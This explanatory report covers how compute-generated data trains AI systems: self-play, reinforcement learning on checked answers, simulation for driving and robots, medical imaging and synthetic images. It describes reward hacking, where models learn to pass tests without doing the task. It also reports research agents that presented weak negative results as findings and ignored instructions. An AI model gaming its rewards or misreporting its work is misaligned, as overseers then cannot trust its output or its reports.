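2. Search before each move. The program simulates 800 continuations, guided by the network's estimates, and favours the moves that the search explored most.
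3. Score the finished game by the rules: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Adjust the network so that its estimates come closer to the final score and to the moves the search favoured. Later games use the adjusted network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it covers far more possibilities. Training brings the first guess closer to those moves, which gives the next search a better starting point.

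AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play the games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network on them, so most of the chips were producing data.

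Each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### The same loop with a language model

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a similar loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with DeepSeek-V3, a pre-trained language model, and a set of questions in mathematics, coding and logic. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones, ran code against tests, and gave credit for following the required format.

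DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

Advantage = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

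After 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. By then the model had written about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions, without being shown how to reason through them. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

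### Problems that the model writes

DeepSeek still needed a supply of questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write its own. Each problem concerns a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For a program that squares a number and adds one, the model might have to:

- work out the output when the input is 3
- find an input that gives 10
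- write the program after seeing that 3 gives 10 and 5 gives 26

Python runs the program, so the correct output is known without a human answer key.

The same model writes the problems and solves them. It earns a reward for each right answer. For each problem it writes, it earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if all succeed or all fail. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in half of them earns 0.5. This pushes the model towards writing problems it can only just solve.

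Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen models. Their method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems by an average of 1.8 points across coding and mathematics. The training used only coding tasks, but it raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to this stage, since the Qwen models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

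### Computer-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The computer can therefore check proofs that are too long for any person to check by hand.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal frontier model, along with Lean versions of proofs. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted 722 papers. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on another AI proof, which human experts had already worked through.

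*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The article says that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

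A single machine-made formal proof may contain more text than all the formal mathematics humans have written. It isn't necessarily as useful for training, because millions of lines about one theorem may repeat similar arguments, while human-written libraries cover many subjects.

These results also can't show how much training on checked answers contributed to the models' abilities, because a finished proof doesn't reveal what the model that produced it was trained on. But MIT Technology Review reports that reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in mathematics and coding, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

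### What people still supply

| System | What compute produced | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games | The rules, the way to represent the board, the design of the search and network |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning and answers | Pre-training text, questions, known answers and tests |
| Absolute Zero | Problems, reasoning and answers | Pre-training text and code, Python, the three types of problem |
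| Riemann proof | Much of the proof | Pre-training text, Lean and its libraries, Alpöge's guidance |

Alpöge contributed substantially. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports his account that he began with an easier version of the setting, then moved the search to one where combining two ideas seemed possible. Claude supplied a key idea near the end. People also have to make sure that a formal statement means what they intend, because a checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

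AlphaZero is the only system in the table that learned without human text or examples. This is possible in chess because the rules define every position, every legal move and the result. A language model needs a good deal of knowledge to understand a question, and it currently gets it from pre-training.

### The price of a verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict can carry a full bit only when half the attempts succeed. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average verdict carries at most:

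H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Information per verdict, at most | Attempts per right answer | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 100 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1,000 | 98% |

DeepSeek's method samples 16 answers to each question. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, all 16 answers would be wrong about 85% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. Questions that the model gets right 99% of the time are just as uninformative, because all 16 answers would usually be right.

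*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. That is about 68 seconds of GPU time for each of the 5.3 million answers. Each bit of information from checking the answers therefore took at least 68 seconds when half the attempts succeeded, and 14 minutes when one in a hundred did. In 68 seconds of pre-training, the same GPU would have processed about 100,000 tokens of text.

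Even at one bit per verdict, all the verdicts in the run would take up less than 0.7 megabytes. This limits how much the model learned from outside, but not how much it gained from computation. All the information in a verdict is also about whether the answer is right, while most of the information in web text is irrelevant to solving mathematics problems.

### More compute on the same problems

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how results improve with reinforcement-learning compute. With the model and the problems fixed, they found an S-shaped curve:

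R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out from training, R₀ is the rate at the start, and C is compute. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, three times C_mid gives 75% of the gain and nine times gives 90%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

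Their main experiments used about 53,000 mathematics problems, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems. This differs from rereading text because the model writes new answers each time, but the gains still level off. The best training method they compared had an estimated ceiling of 61%.

That ceiling depends on more than the supply of problems. In one test, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% with no new problems, and a larger model raised it too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because a curve with a ceiling and a straight line without one (on a logarithmic scale of compute) both fitted its results well. The line must eventually bend, since no success rate can pass 100%, but the runs were too short to show where.

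Developers have had plenty of room to expand this kind of training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. But if reinforcement learning started at 3.75% of pre-training compute, as at DeepSeek, two tenfold increases would take it to nearly four times pre-training compute. After that, it could not grow much faster than total training compute.

### New skill or better use of old knowledge

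Reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME problems that DeepSeek's model solved on an average attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. These averages don't show whether the model gained new skill. If it started with a 15.6% chance on every problem, 16 attempts at a problem would include a right answer 93% of the time, and training would only have to make right answers more likely. If it started out always solving the same 15.6% of problems and never solving the others, reaching 77.9% would require new skill.

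If training on checked answers only brings out what a model already knows, the gains will run out unless pre-training improves, which may require more real text.

Several results suggest that much of the gain comes from knowledge the models already have. Huang and colleagues improved models without a verifier by training them on answers the models rated highly. In the Absolute Zero experiments, larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Qwen model specialised in code also started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead, which suggests that its earlier training on code helped it benefit from the new training.

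Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied, an effect that *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls entropy collapse. One would expect this if training mostly concentrated probability on answers the model could already give.

AlphaZero is the clearest evidence on the other side, because its network began with random parameters and so gained all its skill from the loop. In language models, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning, even though the verifier checks only the answer. Zhao and colleagues' mathematics gains also go beyond practice on the tested task. Models trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, far less than the models that wrote their own problems.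 If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, it could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before.

Bringing out knowledge a model already has could give it new skills. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10 million attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, the model will complete the proof 11% of the time. It may not have learned any new steps, but it can now solve the problem, and its solutions can become training data for harder problems.

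This argument requires a series of problems that get gradually harder, and pre-training has to give the model some chance of solving the problems at each step. So checked answers can take a model well beyond the solutions in its training text, but there is no good evidence yet that they could replace pre-training for a language model.

### Tests that a model can game

A model trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without doing the task. For example, a program that is supposed to sort lists could pass a weak test by storing the expected answers. More compute makes this worse, because a model that makes more attempts is more likely to find a flaw in the test, and training then reinforces the attempts that exploited it.

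DeepSeek scored reasoning with fixed rules because it had found that models learn to exploit a neural network used for scoring, which is called *reward hacking*. But no fixed rule can identify a good answer in writing or general conversation. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore trained two scoring models. The one for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which was better, and the one for safety on 106,000 labelled examples. DeepSeek used such preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, it had trained R1-Zero with checked answers for 10,400 steps.

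### Work without a verifier

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they cite a test of whether AI agents can do original research. All three worked on that test, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

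Researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the papers rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings and given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

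Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. The test shows a gap, but the team would need to repeat it to show that the gap is growing, which it plans to do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar weaknesses. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

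*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives weaker evidence for the same pattern. Two AI reviewers gave five papers by autonomous research agents average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. These scores depend on the AI reviewers' judgement, which is one of the abilities in doubt.

None of this proves that the lack of a verifier causes the gap. Open-ended projects also tend to be longer, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test ignored clear instructions about page limits and time use, which a program could easily have checked. More practice on checkable tasks might fix some of these failures.

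AI reviewers could also supply some of the missing verdicts. The agents had AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, so training a model to satisfy such a reviewer could teach it to write better caveats without improving its research.

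Other work has a clear but slow test. For example, it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. More compute lets a model propose more directions, but it can't make the results arrive sooner.

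## Rare cases and new domains in driving, robotics, medicine and small languages

An *edge case* is a rare event in a setting from which the developer otherwise has plenty of data. A self-driving car may have covered millions of miles of motorway without encountering a truck facing the wrong way. A *new domain* is a setting from which the developer has little data of any kind, such as a newly designed robot hand or a language with few websites. If a developer has N recordings and a share p of them show the event, it has N × p examples to learn from. This number is small for an edge case because p is tiny, even though N is large, and small in a new domain because N is small.

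A driving company already has plenty of recordings of roads, weather and traffic, so its generator only needs to add the truck. In a new domain, the developer lacks recordings of the surroundings, so the generator has to supply those too, and the developer has little real data for checking whether the generated scenes are realistic.

### Ten million miles for one example

Suppose an event happens once in 10 million miles on average. The chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is:

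1 − e^(−m / 10,000,000)

| Aim | Miles of ordinary driving |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance of at least one example | 6.9 million |
| A 95% chance of at least one example | 30 million |
| 100 examples on average | 1 billion |
| 1,000 examples on average | 10 billion |

When Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator, it said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would occur about 20 times in that distance. If the event can take 100 equally likely forms, depending on weather, light and road type, those 20 examples would leave about 82 forms unseen.

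A simulator can start each run just before the event. If a run covers a quarter of a mile, 1,000 encounters take 250 simulated miles instead of 10 billion real ones.

### Altered recordings and generated roads

Engineers can build such runs by taking a recording from a car's cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and replaying it with a change, such as a different route for the car. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting rebuilds the recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which software can show from new angles. The images get worse if the new route strays too far from the original, because the sensors never recorded parts of the scene such as the far side of a parked van.

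A *learned world model* generates the scene instead. It predicts what the sensors would record next, based on recent sensor readings and the car's next action. The driving system reacts to that prediction, and the cycle repeats. Because the world model has learned what vans usually look like, it can fill in the far side of a van with a plausible guess.

Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the weather they want in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the readings a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

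A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". Waymo's new simulator still relies on real data, but from a wider range of sources. Genie 3 learned from video what elephants look like and how they move, and the model presumably learned from Waymo's own recordings how large objects appear to Waymo's lidar. The simulator therefore draws on nearly 200 million miles of driving and a vast amount of other video.

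Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar or how much the cars improve after practising on generated scenes. Such figures would be hard to get for the rarest events. Suppose a car crashes in 1% of simulated encounters with a wrong-way truck, but the simulated trucks behave too predictably and the true rate is 5%. The car would still have a 36% chance of getting through 20 real encounters without a crash, compared with 82% if the true rate were 1%, so a clean record on the road would be only weak evidence about which rate is correct.

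Developers also need real driving data to measure how often the event occurs. If a car meets the event once every 10 million miles and crashes in 1% of those encounters, the event causes one crash per billion miles. If the event is twice as common, it causes twice as many crashes, but simulated encounters can't show how common it is, however many are run.

### The gap between simulation and reality

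Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than cars. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported in 2026 that the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours. Simulators could produce much more data, but they differ from the real world in how things look and how objects respond to touch, which roboticists call the *sim-to-real gap*. A *policy*, the model that turns camera images into movements, may learn to rely on something true only in the simulator.

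Walking learned in simulation transfers well to real robots. Figure trained a model by having a simulated copy of its humanoid robot try to walk millions of times and rewarding the successful attempts. The real robot could then walk using that model. Nearly every maker of humanoids now teaches walking this way, according to Understanding AI.

Handling objects is harder. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. It learned nothing when they rewarded it only for finishing the job, because it never succeeded by chance. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours but used an awkward grip that probably would have failed in reality, because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. After 25 human demonstrations, it needed only about six hours and hammered better.

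The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. For each simulated run, the developer picks random values for lighting, textures, camera positions and friction, so the policy can't depend on any particular value. If the real friction falls within the simulated range, the policy has already trained on similar values. But randomisation can't help if the simulator gets the physics wrong at every setting. For example, if it models cloth as a stiff sheet, changing the friction won't make a simulated shirt fold properly.

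### Simulated and real demonstrations together

Several studies have trained robot policies on real data with and without simulated data, then tested them on real robots. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used six tasks. An arm moved objects around a kitchen and closed a cupboard door, and a humanoid moved cups and milk cartons and poured a ball out of a cup. People recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each task. Software generated thousands more in simulation by adapting a smaller number of human demonstrations to new object positions.

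*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) added about 1,500 simulated runs to 100 real demonstrations. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) tested a robot hand that moves an object within its grip, using 10,000 simulated runs.

| Work | Simulated data only | Real data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues | – | 45.3% | 83.2% |
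| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | – | 52% | 86% |
| *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* | 32.0% | 54.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the first result comes from one task, closing the cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100% with simulated data. Without that task, the average gain falls from 38 points to 27, which is still large.

Simulation helped most where the real demonstrations lacked variety. When Maddukuri and colleagues tested the humanoid on objects that were not in the real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised its success rate from 10% to 80%. The arm's success rate rose from 33% to 50%. More real data of the same kind may not provide this variety. In one test with the robot hand, the success rate stopped improving after about 200 real demonstrations, at 73.3% with real data alone and 93.3% with simulated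 data added.

The real data still mattered, even in tiny amounts. On one humanoid task, Maddukuri and colleagues trained a policy on 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The policy did best, with 95% success, when 99% of the samples used in training came from simulation. When the simulated share was 99.5% or 99.9%, success fell to as low as 60%.

The simulation doesn't have to match reality exactly. Older simulated data made for other tasks raised the average success rate from 45.3% to 76.8%. But when the simulated camera was in the wrong place, success on the same humanoid task fell from 95% to 70%. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, basing the simulated scenes on the real ones added 18 points on average, and doing the same for the robot's behaviour added 10.

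### Policies trained without real robot data

Some more recent projects use no real demonstrations. In *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked at internet pictures of an object, such as a mug, and wrote a program that generates many versions of it by varying features such as height, rim width and handle shape. Other agents checked that the program covered the common shapes and that, for instance, every mug had a closed handle that could hang on a hook. A person then demonstrated the task once in simulation, and an agent adapted the motion to each new object.

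With 10 versions of each object and 1,000 simulated runs per task, the policies scored 57.6% on average on real robots. With 160 versions and 16,000 runs, they scored over 96% on all three tasks. Even with 40 versions and 4,000 runs, they beat policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task by an average of 30%. This result shows how much human effort simulation can save, but not how a single simulated run compares with a real one.

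Dai and colleagues also had the language model GPT-6-Astra write programs to do the same tasks with the same simulated objects. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on the resulting runs failed almost completely on real robots. The programs' movements had odd pauses and uneven speeds, and the robot often reached for things its wrist camera couldn't see. Checking only that the mug ended up on its hook would miss these flaws.

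In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on tasks that required both walking and handling objects. They rebuilt real scenes in simulation from smartphone pictures and turned 45 simulated demonstrations into 4,800. Training on these gave 66.7% success on complete tasks, 20 percentage points more than training on real demonstrations. Generating the data was only 1.8 times as fast as recording it on a real robot, so simulated data can still take considerable time to produce.

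*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes the largest of these efforts, with 1.7 million simulated runs. Its model, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of real attempts to pick things up and put them down. A rival model, π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%. Most of this 40-point lead seems to come from a better model, although *MolmoB0T* attributes it to the data. When the researchers trained a copy of an older rival design on the same simulated runs, it succeeded 46.5% of the time. That result still suggests that simulated data can match or slightly beat a large amount of real data.

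MolmoBot was much less reliable with doors. A version trained specifically for doors grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered with the tests. The researchers left cloth, rope, food and liquids for later work because current simulators model them too poorly.

None of these policies learned only from simulation. MolmoBot started from a model that had learned from huge numbers of real images and captions. The 66.7% in *Zero-HLM* came from a version of Nvidia's GR00T, and *GR00T N1* (2025) describes training an earlier version on real robot data, human videos and synthetic data. These projects replaced real data only in the last stage of training, on the robot's own task.

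### Half a million hours of human hands

Other companies are trying to collect enough real data that simulation becomes unnecessary. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes training on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week. It found that the error in predicting a robot's next action on a new task followed a power law:

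L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pre-training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. The formula resembles the data term in the Chinchilla law, but it includes no minimum loss that remains however much data is added. Models with more pre-training data also did better on real robots, but the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

By April 2026, the dataset had grown to half a million hours, all from people wearing recording devices rather than from robots. Generalist reported that its next model, GEN-1, needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each new task. On a set of simple tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, it averaged 99% success, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pre-training. Generalist chose the tasks and says others it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also had a better training method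 and more compute than GEN-0, so the additional hours explain only part of the improvement. The results show that a robot can do well without large simulated datasets, but they don't show whether simulation could have replaced some of the recorded hours.

Even half a million hours may be far too little for general-purpose robots. *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (Jang, 2026) argues that developers should train world models on 100 million hours of video from cameras worn by people. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting it would take about 190 years. Jang, a researcher at Nvidia writing in a personal capacity, hopes that smart glasses will eventually record such video as people go about their daily lives. In his group's experiments, 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or another robot improved a world model's results on new tasks by more than 42%. But Jang admits that robots trained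 this way often attempt the right movement and carry it out badly.

### Levine's argument for real experience

Sergey Levine, of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a leading critic of relying on *surrogate data*, which is data from anything other than the robot doing the real task. Examples include simulators, hand-held grippers and videos of people. In September 2025, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two reasons for putting real data first.

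Patel asked Levine why robots can't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine replied that a pilot in a simulator knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft, and so pays attention to whatever will carry over. A model trained on both simulated and real data learns them as two separate tasks, and so treats the simulation more like a flying game to be won. Levine expects models to make better use of simulation once they have learned a lot from real data, just as language models became able to learn from synthetic text after training on human text.

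The second is that "information about the world needs to get injected into the system" from somewhere, even though a simulator lets a robot practise and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. People supplied that information to older simulators by writing down the laws of motion, while a learned world model gets it from recordings.

Levine also argued against surrogate data in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". One commenter took its point to be that a more capable model gets better at telling surrogate data from real data, so less of what it learns carries over. Another replied that enough randomisation might prevent this, and that simulators might improve faster than models learn to spot them. Levine remarked that, of the many readers who found the essay obvious, about half thought it obviously right and half obviously wrong.

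Those who rely on simulation answer that variety can make up for inaccuracy. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the MolmoBot project at the Allen Institute for AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that his team had bet on overcoming the gap between simulation and reality "with large amounts of diversity in simulation". Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, argues that a model forced to adapt to enough simulated worlds and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

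Levine's second point follows from the data processing inequality and is hard to dispute. But the information doesn't have to come from robots. A simulator can use the laws of motion to work out how a rigid mug will fall, and internet photos show what mugs look like. *SimScale* combined the two and worked on real mugs. GEN-1 also counts against a strict version of Levine's view, because its half a million hours of data came from people's hands and would count as surrogate data. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that a robot needs a broad foundation of real data from some source and, at the end of training, data that closely match its own body and task. Levine was still arguing for real-world data in May 2026, in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, an interview with Heater (2026).

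### Rare conditions and unfamiliar hospitals

Medicine has both edge cases, such as rare conditions, and new domains, such as hospitals with different scanners and patients. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how much real data helps with each. They further trained two openly available models for reading chest X-rays on between 30,000 and 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

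The table shows results for the better of the two models at finding medical conditions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more of the patients who have a condition and raises fewer false alarms.

| Condition | Share of X-rays | Score before | Score after 3.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 10.4% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
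| Thickened airway walls | 0.6% | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |

Real data helped more with these rare conditions than with the common one, but the scores stayed low. On average, ten times as many images raised the score by about 3% of its value. For rib fractures, 30,000 of the hospital's own images were enough to beat the original model, which had trained on about half a million chest X-rays from elsewhere. A set of 30,000 images would contain only about 100 cases of swollen lymph nodes.

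More compute would do little about this shortage, because a hospital with 100 cases would still have only those cases to learn from. The full run on 3.5 million images took about 1,300 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the compute used to generate the FinePhrase text dataset.

Images from one hospital may not help at another. Ilse and colleagues also tested the models on a public collection of X-rays from a different source. After training on the Mayo images, the score of the model in the table rose from 52.0 to 58.9, but the other model's score fell from 60.2 to 57.7. The researchers suspect the second model had lost some of what it had learned about other kinds of images.

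This caution also applies to synthetic medical images. A generator trained on Mayo's X-rays could produce many more images of rib fractures, but they would reflect Mayo's scanners and its patients, 87% of whom are white. A fair test would therefore need real patients from hospitals that supplied no images to the generator. The same applies to surgery. NVIDIA's *Which foundation models are best for training surgical robots* recommends its Cosmos world models for producing practice video when few real procedures have been recorded, but reports no measurements from surgery.

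Machine-made labels are a safer use of synthetic data because the images remain real. Ilse and colleagues had a language model read the radiologists' reports and list the tubes and lines in each patient's chest. Adding these labels to the first model's training made it better at tracing tubes in another outside collection. For lines placed in large veins, the error fell from 48.3 to 40.0. The information came from the radiologists, and the language model put it into a form the X-ray model could use more easily.

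### What translation leaves out

Translation from English is the obvious source of synthetic text for a language with few websites. *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SynTrans, a method that translates fact-rich English text into languages with little training data. Models trained on the translations gained knowledge of the world, but the text was less fluent.

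Translation from English can supply facts recorded in English, such as how vaccines work, but not facts that nobody has written down in English, such as how a local court usually handles land disputes, or the ways native speakers joke and make polite requests. It also requires a model that can already translate into the small language. If the translation model was trained on the same few websites, its mistakes will end up in the training text, and a new model trained on more translations than native writing may learn those mistakes as normal usage.

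Zhu and colleagues' second method, SynRank, keeps the native text and uses synthetic text as examples of good writing to train a classifier, which picks the best real pages from a noisy collection. The classifier performed as well as filtering rules written by human experts, and models trained on its selections did much better on tasks that require knowledge. Stricter filtering improved results even though it left less text to train on. SynRank saves the work of expert filtering and helps a developer make better use of existing pages, but it can't add to a collection that is too small.

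### Where synthetic data worked

Synthetic data worked best where people already knew the rules and a computer could apply them. Simulators can calculate how a foot meets the ground or how a mug slides into a gripper, and robots trained on those calculations do well. But no one has equations for how a rare disease looks on an unfamiliar scanner or how speakers of a small language make a polite request. A generator has to learn these from real examples, which the developer lacks.

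A little real data from the target setting also helped a lot. Twenty real demonstrations kept a thousand simulated ones useful, and an hour of robot data was enough to adapt what GEN-1 had learned from human hands. New domains are therefore easier than they first appear, provided someone can record a small sample and the developer has plenty of data from related settings.

It also helps if real tests are easy to run. Dai and colleagues found through more than 5,000 trials on real robots that data from programs with near-perfect scores in simulation was almost worthless. A driving company can stage some rare events on a test track, but it would have to drive about 50 billion miles to encounter 5,000 natural examples of an event that happens once in 10 million miles.

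## Where synthetic data falls short of diverse real data

A model that generates pictures or text learned to do so from real pictures or text, so a developer who needs training data may be able to use those real examples directly. Many experiments that favour synthetic data did not test this alternative.

### A fair comparison

In a fair test, one model trains on real examples and another trains on the same number of synthetic examples, with equal compute. If generating the synthetic examples takes a lot of compute, that counts toward the synthetic model's total. Researchers test both models on real data, because a model trained on synthetic examples will do well on similar synthetic examples. They can also select relevant examples from the generator's training set to train the real-data model.

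*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes what goes wrong when only the synthetic data in a comparison is chosen to suit the tests. An earlier method, SynCLR, trained an image-recognition model on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion to suit particular tests. That model beat one trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. But Stable Diffusion had also been trained on LAION-2B, so by the data processing inequality its pictures could add no information to that collection. Most of the real pictures did not suit the tests, so the comparison couldn't separate the benefit of generating pictures from the benefit of choosing relevant ones.

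### Retrieved photographs against generated pictures

Geng and colleagues separated the two. They further trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for five recognition tests. For each test, they used either images generated by Stable Diffusion or relevant images retrieved from LAION-2B. They filtered both sets the same way and removed retrieved images that also appeared in the tests. The table shows the results for telling aircraft models apart, the test on which earlier work had found the largest gains from synthetic images.

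| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated images | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated images | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated images | About 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved images | About 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved images | 82.7% |

On one test, it took about 33 generated images to match one real image. On the other four, real images did at least as well as the same number of generated ones. Adding generated aircraft images to the full set of real ones lowered accuracy.

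These scores come from a simple classifier that Geng and colleagues fitted to the model's output using real labelled photographs. Without that classifier, the model scored 28.9% at naming the aircraft after training on 500,000 generated images, and 39.5% after training on 15,000 real ones. The generated pictures apparently taught it more about what aircraft look like in general than about which aircraft is which.

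Retrieving real data requires the generator's training set, which most commercial developers keep private. The supply is also finite, since a caption search found only 139,000 real aircraft images after filtering.

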